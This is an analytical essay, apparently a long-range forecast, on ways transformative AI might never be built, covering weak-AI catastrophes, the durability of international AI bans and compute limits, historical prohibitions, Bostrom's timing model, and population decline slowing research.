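The danger from weak AI, unlike that from asteroids, depends on how capable the AI is. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI goes through a harmless stage, when it is too weak to help cause a permanent stop, and then a dangerous stage, when it could help but is not yet transformative. During the dangerous stage, transformative AI arrives at a rate b of 20% a year, and weak AI causes a permanent stop at a rate c of 0.5% a year. The chance that this stage ends in a permanent stop is the pre-empted share, c / (b + c), which is 0.5/20.5, or 2.4%. The length of the harmless stage does not affect this chance. If the harmless stage lasts 20 years on average, transformative AI is about 25 years away. A forecaster who applied the 0.5% rate to all 25 years would put the chance of a permanent stop at 11%, more than four times the correct figure.

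The chance that such a catastrophe prevents transformative AI depends on how long AI stays dangerous without becoming transformative. If AI takes 20 years on average to become transformative, instead of five, the chance rises to 9.1%. If progress almost stalls, so that transformative AI arrives at a rate of only 1% a year, it reaches 33%. If current methods are nearly exhausted, the risk therefore depends on whether they run out before or after AI can help design a new pathogen. Grey and Segerie note that, depending on its path, AI progress could bring either a longer period of catastrophic risk or the sudden appearance of existential risk. A sudden jump would shorten the dangerous stage and so lower the chance that transformative AI is never built.

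This link also violates the assumption of independence behind the naive arrival curve. Weak AI can stop the work only in futures that have already reached the dangerous stage, which are the ones closest to transformative AI. The naive curve is therefore too low, as it is when an arms race brings both AI and war closer. At the rates above, transformative AI would arrive within 50 years in 89.1% of futures if nothing stopped it, while the naive curve gives 88.5%. If the danger were ten times greater, at 5% a year, the naive curve would give 83.8%.

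Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for several links of this kind. They expected the risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics to rise as AGI approached, and the risk from natural pandemics to fall as biotechnology improved. A forecaster who predicts an earlier arrival of AGI should therefore also move much of the danger earlier, because keeping the old yearly hazards would understate the danger in the years just before arrival.

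### Disasters that lead to restrictions or to a race

A disaster too small to end civilization could still prevent transformative AI if it led governments to ban the technology permanently. The Hugging Face incident had a much milder effect. OpenAI gave the incident and Astra's hacking ability as reasons to strengthen its safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and resumed its largest planned run on 28 August. These delays were voluntary and lasted weeks, and the incident caused no reported deaths.

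A disaster that killed millions of people would put far more pressure on governments to act, but they might not all respond by slowing AI down. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 government officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants recommended different policies, partly because they disagreed about whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. Their choices in an exercise are weak evidence of what governments would do in a real pandemic.

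Military competition could bring transformative AI sooner, because governments that wanted the weapons would have reason to fund better AI. The table shows some possible responses to a disaster during the dangerous stage, again with illustrative rates.

| Response | AI arrives (b) | Permanent stop (c) | Average wait if nothing stops AI | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% a year | 0.5% a year | 5 years | 2.4% |
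| Better defences against pandemics | 20% | 0.25% | 5 years | 1.2% |
| Temporary restrictions on AI | 5% | 0.1% | 20 years | 2.0% |
| Arms race | 40% | 1% | 2.5 years | 2.4% |
| Arms race with much riskier weapons | 40% | 2% | 2.5 years | 4.8% |

An arms race raises the chance that transformative AI is never built only if it increases the danger by a larger factor than it speeds up progress. Restrictions lower that chance only if they reduce the danger by a larger factor than they slow research. If they cut the annual chance of building transformative AI to 5% but left the annual chance of a catastrophe that prevents it at 0.5%, the chance of never building it would rise to 9.1%, because weak AI would have four times as long to do harm. Participants in the RAND exercises gave top priority to better surveillance and early warning of disease, which would reduce the danger without slowing AI.

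The table assumes that every restriction eventually ends. If the restrictions in the third row had a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, the chance that transformative AI never arrives would rise from 2.0% to 11.8%. Most of the risk from a smaller disaster would then come from the ban that followed, so the estimate depends mainly on how likely such a ban is to be permanent.

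## Whether a global ban on advanced AI could last indefinitely

Governments worried about AI could impose a pause that ends on a set date, a ban that ends once certain conditions hold, or a permanent ban. A pause only delays transformative AI, as does a conditional ban if its conditions are eventually met and governments then lift it. For a ban alone to prevent transformative AI, it must stay in force everywhere forever, which is possible only if the chance of it lapsing in a given year falls towards zero fast enough.

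Whether a ban is called conditional or permanent does not determine how long it lasts. A conditional ban is permanent if nobody can ever satisfy its conditions, and a ban that its founders call permanent may collapse within ten years.

### Four proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted this "global ban" with the temporary pause that campaigners had requested in 2023. The statement's wording makes the ban conditional,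 but it could still last a very long time, because researchers disagree deeply about the danger and the text does not name anyone to decide when they have reached a consensus.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. Its drafters suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. They clearly expect AI development to resume.

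In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes signatories who wanted the tools for different purposes. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague promised to fight to ensure that "we don't pause forever".

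In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and added that progress would still seem fast. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | When it would end | Kind |
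|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Conditional ban |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | When development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Conditional ban, perhaps for decades |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Preparation for a possible slowdown |
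| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | The speed at which companies improve AI | No set date | Slowdown |

None of the four is a permanent ban, so a forecaster who expects one of them to succeed should mostly push back their predicted arrival date for transformative AI.

Whether a ban prevents transformative AI also depends on what it prohibits. If it covered only superintelligence, a company could still build AI that did most office work as cheaply as people do, which would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. MIRI's draft would probably block that system, since it aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. But it makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars, and one of Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI was a system that could transform science without matching people in most other domains. Even a perfectly enforced treaty might therefore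 allow some kinds of transformative AI.

### Governments in late 2026

The two governments whose agreement matters most did not welcome Amodei's proposal for an AI slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the proposal's supporters of trying to preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei also wants to limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that Amodei expects coordination with authoritarian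 governments to be considerably harder than coordination among democracies.

CBS News reported in September 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to open a channel on AI safety (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). The Chinese statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, The Express Tribune, September 2026). A dialogue would fit the opening stage of MIRI's plan, which begins with transparency and measures to build confidence, but it does not commit either side to slowing down.

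In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei meant them as a minimum, and objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself. So at the end of 2026, the proposals under discussion concerned safety standards and the speed of progress. A worldwide ban would require the US and Chinese governments to change their positions substantially, perhaps after a disaster.

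### What would keep a ban in force

Inspectors could enforce a ban on large training runs because today's methods need a lot of specialized equipment. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

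To find hidden chips, governments would follow sales records, look for unusual power consumption, carry out inspections and reward whistleblowers. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview. That estimate assumes that people do the research. If AI systems did much of it, as the companies expect, interviews would reveal less.

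Controlling chip production could be even more effective. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, so a secret project that could not replace its chips would lose computing power as they wore out. But the draft treaty lets factories and existing chips remain in use, so a country that abandoned it could quickly start a large training run. If the parties scrapped the chips and dismantled the supply chain, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. These controls would also weaken if more countries learned to make advanced chips, as many probably would over a century or two.

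The incentives are harder to manage than the equipment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. A company that slows down alone loses customers without making the world much safer. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, China's leading company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement would hold until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the two countries would be enough to begin with, because others would follow.

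A ban becomes more likely to fail as more parties become able to break it. Suppose two powers could build advanced AI and each has a 0.2% chance a year of breaking the ban. Their combined rate is 0.4% a year, and the ban has a 67% chance of surviving a century. If 20 parties could build it, with the same chance each, the ban's chance of surviving a century falls to 1.8%.

A state would gain nothing by cheating on a ban if superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. MIRI's drafters expect leaders who understood this to support a treaty for their own sake. Their support could get a ban started, but for it to be permanent, leaders would have to keep believing this for centuries while the ban prevented anyone from testing it.

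### How fast a fixed limit loses its effect

MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to train AI to a given level by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval under MIRI's draft, would achieve 4.2 years from now what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

The limit on groups of chips would lose its effect even faster. To keep the same level of control, governments would have to cut it from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. After two and a half years they would have to monitor every H100.

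The same figures show what a secret project could do within the limit. An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 5 × 10²³ in a year. They would need eight years to match the training run for DeepSeek-R1. After 1.9 years of algorithmic progress, they would need one year.

Cheaper hardware would also make a ban harder to sustain. Epoch AI has estimated that AI chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. If algorithmic progress also cuts the computation needed to a third each year, the cost of reaching a given level of AI would fall by a factor of 3.9 annually. Work that needs $500,000 of chips now would need $1,000 worth in about 4.6 years, an amount most companies and many households could afford.

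The drafters would therefore also ban research that improves general AI algorithms. The next table shows how long the two limits would last if such a ban slowed progress without stopping it.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | One chip can do what 16 do today | 10²² FLOP can do what 10²⁴ does today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (historical rate) | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 6.8 years | 11.4 years |
| 20% | 15 years | 25 years |
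| 5% | 57 years | 94 years |
| 1% | 279 years | 463 years |

Even if a research ban slowed progress to 5% a year, which would be a remarkable success, the limits would stop working within a century. For a ban to be permanent, either progress must stop altogether or governments must keep tightening the limits until they are policing ordinary computers. MIRI's drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

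Progress also comes in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little computing power from the start that it would fall below the thresholds.

Efficiency cannot improve forever, and nobody knows how many operations transformative AI requires. If the minimum is very high, a limit on chips could hold for as long as governments enforced it. But the human brain's low power consumption suggests that the physical minimum is far below what today's data centres use. Researchers achieved the historical rate of progress with large budgets, which they would lose under a ban. A forecaster could reasonably expect much slower progress as a result, but could hardly expect it to stop for several centuries while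 the rest of science continued and chips improved for other purposes.

### Older prohibitions

Past prohibitions give some idea of how long a ban might survive, and of how much depends on whether people want the banned technology.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, is the most discouraging example. The Soviet Union helped to found it, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Violations of an AI ban might be easier to detect, because MIRI's draft provides for inspectors, which the convention lacks, and a training run would probably use far more electricity than a germ laboratory. Still, a major power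 broke the convention almost from the start, when most armies had little use for such weapons.

Reproductive technology offers a more encouraging, though mixed, precedent for a lasting ban. Many countries banned human cloning soon after scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nobody has verifiably cloned a human being since, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But few people want a cloned child. Germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit, attracts more interest because it could prevent genetic disease. Several European countries agreed to prohibit it in a 1997 convention. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm against it with only a small team, announcing in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

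The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Almost every country has stopped making nearly all of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers found substitutes for use in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and monitoring stations can detect the banned gases from far away. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, after which emissions fell. Specialized AI might replace some uses of general AI, but a government that wants a decisive military advantage would not accept a weaker substitute, and air monitoring cannot detect a better algorithm.

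Japan's restrictions on guns are the longest-lasting case. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them widely. In the seventeenth century the Tokugawa rulers restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops, and Noel Perrin argues in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the country largely returned to the sword. Later historians have pointed out that farmers kept many guns to protect their crops. The restrictions worked for about 250 years because the country was at peace under one authority that kept foreigners away. They became untenable after American warships arrived in 1853.

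Nuclear testing is a closer parallel to AI, because governments clearly value what it offers them. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* describes near-universal support for the test-ban treaty three decades after it was concluded in 1996, but also warns of new dangers to the norm against testing. The treaty has never come into force, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested weapons since 1996. The established nuclear powers can also do without tests more easily because they have past results and computer simulations.

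| Prohibition | Length by 2026 | Was the technology in demand? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 51 years in force | Little, for most armies | Major secret breach until about 1992 |
| Human cloning | About 29 years | Very little | No verified breach |
| Germline editing | About 29 years | Some | Breach in 2018 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 39 years | Yes, but substitutes existed | Mostly kept; one large breach detected |
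| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | About 250 years, now over | Little during the long peace | Restricted but never eliminated |
| Nuclear tests | 30 years | Yes | Three countries have broken the norm |

The bans with the fewest violations covered technologies that few people wanted or that were easy to replace. Demand for AI is much stronger, since companies, armies, patients and scientists all have reasons to want better systems. A few famous cases cannot give a reliable failure rate for bans, but they make it hard to argue that a ban on AI would last unusually long.

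Even if a ban lasted a long time, that would not show it was permanent. A ban with the same chance of lapsing every year and a 50% chance of lasting 250 years, as the Tokugawa restrictions did, would have only a 6% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

### A world regime that never falls

The Tokugawa restrictions ended when foreigners arrived, but a world government would face no outside powers. Grey and Segerie's list of existential risks from AI includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. If such a regime opposed AI, its ban might last much longer than a treaty between rivals.

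*The Totalitarian Threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), examines how a totalitarian world government could last. Caplan thought that past totalitarian governments had weakened partly because new leaders did not share their founders' convictions, and partly because people could compare their lives with those in freer countries. A world government would remove the comparison, and technologies such as better surveillance, longer lives for leaders and genetic screening for obedience could help preserve the convictions. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. His estimate was 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1% if it did not fall at all. These are one scholar's guesses, and even a regime that lasted 1,000 years would not be permanent and might want AI for itself.

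Successions would be a weak point for any regime run by people. If a new leader took over every 20 years, there would be 50 successions in 1,000 years. If each new leader had a 99% chance of keeping the ban, it would have a 61% chance of lasting that long, but only an 8% chance if the figure for each leader were 95%.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) describe how a regime could avoid this problem in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. AGI could store a precise description of the regime's goals and copy it without error, and AI systems that do not age could enforce them. They argue that institutions built this way could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

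An enforcement mechanism that depends on AGI cannot support a permanent ban on building AGI. A regime that used AGI to stop anyone else from building AI would already have built transformative AI, so a forecaster should count that future as one in which transformative AI arrives. Without AGI, the regime would have to rely on human officials, who grow old, disagree, take bribes and sometimes change their minds.

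This argument makes a permanent ban less likely, but it does not rule one out. Weaker AI can already recognize faces and read messages, and it might let a small group watch everyone even if it could not do most human work. The regime Caplan describes would not need AGI either. If such a regime arose, its rulers might not stop at weaker AI. Without foreign rivals they would have less reason to race, but they would still face illness, death and plots, which more capable AI might help them avoid.

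### Bostrom's warning about a permanent pause

Bostrom, who proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, now worries that a pause could become permanent by accident. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he leaves aside the interests of future generations and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, if it might kill everyone but might also cure disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

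In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it if it doesn't kill them. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone, building it now increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate with it (1/1,400), p₀ the chance of catastrophe if people build it today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. In Bostrom's model, the wait that maximizes life expectancy is

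t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If research cuts the risk by 10% each year, r is about 0.105. The best wait is then about eight months for an initial risk of 20% and about nine years for an initial risk of 50%, while at 5% it is best not to wait at all. The model recommends never building superintelligence only if the risk is above 97% and safety research makes almost no progress. Other versions of the model, in which people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, change the waiting times but usually still give delays of a few years at most.

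Bostrom sees a permanent ban as a serious loss, and he lists several ways a pause could become permanent. This is unlikely when a leading company spends its lead on extra safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that stigmatized AI. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because work could not continue in any country, and the system that enforced it might drift towards totalitarianism.

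Bostrom describes how a pause could continue without anyone choosing to make it permanent. Officials could postpone AI each time the planned date arrived, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water for another minute. The delays could continue even if each official reasoned consistently, because the people in charge might always be healthy, middle-aged and able to wait decades, and their successors would have the same reasons for delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one actor dominated or an international body had broad discretion over timing.

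The chance that a ban keeps being renewed falls quickly over time unless each renewal is almost certain. If an international council reviewed a ban every ten years and had a 90% chance of extending it each time, the ban would have a 35% chance of lasting through ten reviews and a 0.5% chance of lasting through fifty. Renewal might become more certain over time if AI became taboo or if the council's power depended on the ban.

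MIRI's drafters, who published their case for a long halt before Bostrom's paper, argue that a five-year pause might not be enough because nobody knows how difficult alignment will be. They add that governments could always end a long halt early. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since regulators of industries such as nuclear power act against risks hundreds of times smaller. Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive matters a great deal, because if future generations count too, extinction is far worse than delay. He acknowledges that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

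The drafters concede that their treaty would create some risk of totalitarianism, but they expect a greater risk from the present course, in which perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI has also criticized "Pacing the Frontier" for implying that better security and oversight would be enough. He thinks such measures would be useless against machines that rapidly improve themselves.

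Supporters of a halt can credibly deny that they want a permanent ban, because their proposals provide for an end. They are less able to rule out a halt that becomes permanent anyway. MIRI's draft treaty leaves the exact conditions for ending the halt open to debate, and a council dominated by two powers would interpret them. But MIRI also thinks the treaty might fail before it had served its purpose, through covert projects or countries outside it. The erosion of compute limits makes early failure look more likely than permanence.

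Even a temporary ban leaves more time for another danger to permanently prevent transformative AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments impose a worldwide ban and a 5% chance that such a ban never lapses. Suppose also that temporary bans last 50 years on average and that other dangers have a 0.05% chance each year of permanently preventing transformative AI. Permanent bans would then add one percentage point to the probability that transformative AI is never built, and the added delay from temporary bans would add about half a point. If the chance that a ban never lapses were 20%, the total would be about 4.4 points, nearly all of it from permanent bans.

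## Population decline and the end of research growth

If people keep having too few children to replace themselves, the number of researchers will eventually shrink, and technical progress could fade away before anyone builds transformative AI. Unlike a war or a treaty, this would happen gradually, with the chance of success falling each year.

The argument depends on the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once. A better way of baking can improve every loaf in the world, whereas a single loaf feeds only one family. A larger population contains more people who might find such improvements, and everybody benefits from what they find. Many economic models explain growth this way, usually assuming a constant or rising population. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) worked out what happens in these models if the population falls.

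### The ceiling on knowledge

The models describe the discovery of ideas with an equation that can be written as

dA/dt = θL^λA^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If it is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, new ones are harder because people have already found the easy ones. Jones treats everyone as a possible discoverer, so L falls at the same rate as the population.

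Suppose that L falls at a constant rate n, so that L = L₀e^(−nt). Moving the terms in A to one side and integrating from today to time t gives, for φ below 1,

[A(t)^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)] / (1 − φ) = θL₀^λ × (1 − e^(−λnt)) / (λn)

The right-hand side adds up all the research done by time t. As t increases, e^(−λnt) shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds θL₀^λ/(λn), however long people continue. Knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling:

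A* = [A₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)θL₀^λ/(λn)]^(1/(1−φ))

If transformative AI requires more knowledge than A*, nobody ever builds it.

Case studies that Jones cites suggest that φ is about −2 if λ is 1. Each time knowledge doubles, it then takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. If productivity now grows by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, Jones calculates that income per person would level off at 60% to 90% above today's with these values or a similar pair with λ at 3/4. If φ were 1, as in some older models, income would level off at 170% above today's. When φ is negative, Jones estimates that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. Those figures match a population decline of 0.5% a year, and at 1% the same formula gives about 49 to 73 years.

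Knowledge has a ceiling in this model only because the population keeps falling. A constant population of even a few million would keep adding to knowledge without limit, though more and more slowly. The model also assumes that knowledge is never lost. The economist Michael Kremer, whom Jones cites, noted that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years, but he thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

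### A hundred years of research

The result is easier to apply if we measure research in years of today's effort. With λ at 1, the total done by time t is

R(t) = (1 − e^(−nt)) / n

and the total that people will ever do is 1/n. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years' worth. If it falls by 0.5% a year, the total is 200. The value of φ affects how much knowledge each year of effort produces, but not how many years of effort are available.

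Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI needs another 150 years' worth of research at the current rate. If research falls by 1% a year, the total never exceeds 100 years' worth, so transformative AI is never built. At 0.5%, the limit is 200 years' worth, and transformative AI arrives when 1 − e^(−0.005t) equals 150/200, which takes about 277 years.

| Research needed, in years of today's effort | Constant number of researchers | Falling by 0.5% a year | Falling by 1% a year |
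|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 years | 21 years | 22 years |
| 50 | 50 years | 58 years | 69 years |
| 90 | 90 years | 120 years | 230 years |
| 150 | 150 years | 277 years | Never |
| 250 | 250 years | Never | Never |

Population decline hardly matters if AI needs 20 years of research, because the number of researchers would still be close to today's. If AI needs almost as much research as a shrinking population could ever do, the delay is very long, and other dangers have more time to stop the work. If the chance of something else permanently stopping it is 0.05% a year, the chance of that happening before AI arrives is about 7% if the research takes 150 years and 13% if it takes 277.

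A total of 100 years is large relative to past research, which was mostly done on a much smaller scale. If effort had always grown by 4% a year, all the research in history would add up to 25 years at today's level, a quarter of what would remain. The total is also larger if λ is below 1, because researchers then duplicate some of one another's work and losing some of them slows progress less. With λ at 3/4, the totals of 100 and 200 years become 133 and 267.

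### How soon the population will peak

The UN (2024) expected the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. *World Population Prospects 2024* (UN Population Division, 2024) gave an 80% probability of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected a new edition in July 2026 (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*, 2026), but the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report that October.

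Some economists expect world population to peak much sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate, the number of births per woman that keeps a population stable. This rate is about 2.1 in rich countries, but they put it nearer 2.2 for the world because more children die young in poor countries. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. In recent data, 37 countries recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

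Fertility has fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, the groups that forecasters had relied on to keep the average up. Pielke (2025) reports in *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* that Colombia's rate is 1.06, well below that of the United States. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that country-specific trends now drive the decline, and that 219 of the 236 trends they estimated are downward.

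These fertility rates can be used to estimate a limit on research. If a generation lasts 30 years and the replacement rate is 2.1 children per woman, a population with a constant fertility rate f eventually shrinks by a fraction of about ln(2.1/f)/30 each year.

| Births per woman | Eventual yearly decline | Total research after the decline begins, in years of effort at its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 195 |
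| 1.5 | 1.1% | 89 |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | 54 |
| 1.0 | 2.5% | 40 |

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that fertility will settle near 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will sustain 1.8. The illustration's decline of 1% a year corresponds to a world average of about 1.56, which is low but plausible on their view. In the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, the population falls from 8.9 billion in 2053 to 7 billion in 2100, an average of 0.5% a year. Wood Mackenzie considers that scenario more extreme than the UN's next revision is likely to be.

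The date of the peak matters because research continues at full strength until then. Suppose that research effort stays in proportion to the population, which falls by 1% a year after the peak. If the population peaks in the mid-2080s, as the UN projects, all future research would add up to about 190 years of research at today's level. If it peaks in 2056, the total would be about 140 years. A technology that needed 150 years of research would arrive around 2200 in the first case and never in the second. Both totals are somewhat too high, because the working-age population will start to fall before the whole population does.

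### Whether low fertility would last

*After the Spike* (2025), by the economists Spears and Geruso, makes the best-known case that depopulation threatens progress. The "spike" is the brief period in which billions of people are alive. Spears and Geruso think no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves. They would prefer the population to stabilize, but concede that "nobody yet knows how to stabilize a depopulating world".

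*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not recovered. Government incentives can raise births in a given year by persuading couples to have children sooner, without much changing how many they have in the end. Singapore, whose fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025 from 1.24 a decade earlier, has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026.

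No known mechanism pushes fertility back to replacement. Weil (2024) takes this view in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick add that a small change in behaviour can have a large effect on fertility, since people have children in whole numbers. If half of all women had one child fewer, a fertility rate of 1.8 would drop to 1.3.

Jones also argues that waiting could make recovery harder. Parents have fewer children than would be best for society because they do not take into account that their children's discoveries would benefit everyone. A government could correct this by encouraging larger families. But if it waits too long, the few remaining researchers add so little to existing knowledge that an extra child's future ideas are worth almost nothing, and even a perfectly informed government may no longer find larger families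 worthwhile.

All of this makes low fertility likely for the rest of this century, but the argument that population decline could prevent transformative AI forever holds only if low fertility lasts much longer. If the population fell by 1% a year, people would take about 230 years to do 90% of the research they would ever do. If the population stabilized at any point, total research would no longer have a ceiling, although reaching a distant goal could take much longer. A few decades of low fertility are weak evidence about birth rates in the twenty-third century.

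### What could keep research going

Jones's basic model ties research directly to the number of people, but other factors also affect research. The table assumes that the population falls by 1% a year and that AI needs 150 years of research at today's rate. The size of each change is illustrative.

| Change | Total future research | AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years' worth | Never |
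| The pool of researchers doubles at once | 200 | 139 years |
| The share of people in research grows by 1% a year until it is ten times higher | 330 | 150 years |
| The population stops falling after 100 years | No limit | 336 years |
| Better tools raise each researcher's output by 2% a year indefinitely | No limit | 92 years |

**A larger share of people in research.** Only a small part of the population does research, so the share could grow for a long time. In the table, a tenfold increase holds research at today's level for 230 years before it starts to fall. This growth is temporary because the share cannot exceed 100%. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights an estimate that temporary forces account for about 1.7 points of the roughly 2% annual growth in American incomes since the 1950s. Ageing could also reduce the share. Fernández-Villaverde expects retirees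 to become the dominant voting bloc and spending on their pensions and health care to crowd out schools, according to The Freedom Frequency.

Better education has a similar limit. Jones points out that every generation starts school knowing nothing, so sixteen years of schooling can give each one a high level of skill, but that level can't rise exponentially forever.

Jones also expects gains from "finding new Einsteins", talented people whom poverty in China and India, or barriers against women, kept out of research. This could happen much faster than a change in birth rates and would multiply the number of researchers, but only once, and fertility is falling fast in many of the countries where they live. Africa is the main exception. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projects that Africa's share of the world's population will rise from 19% in 2025 to 26% in 2050, so the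 effect of population decline on research will depend a good deal on African universities.

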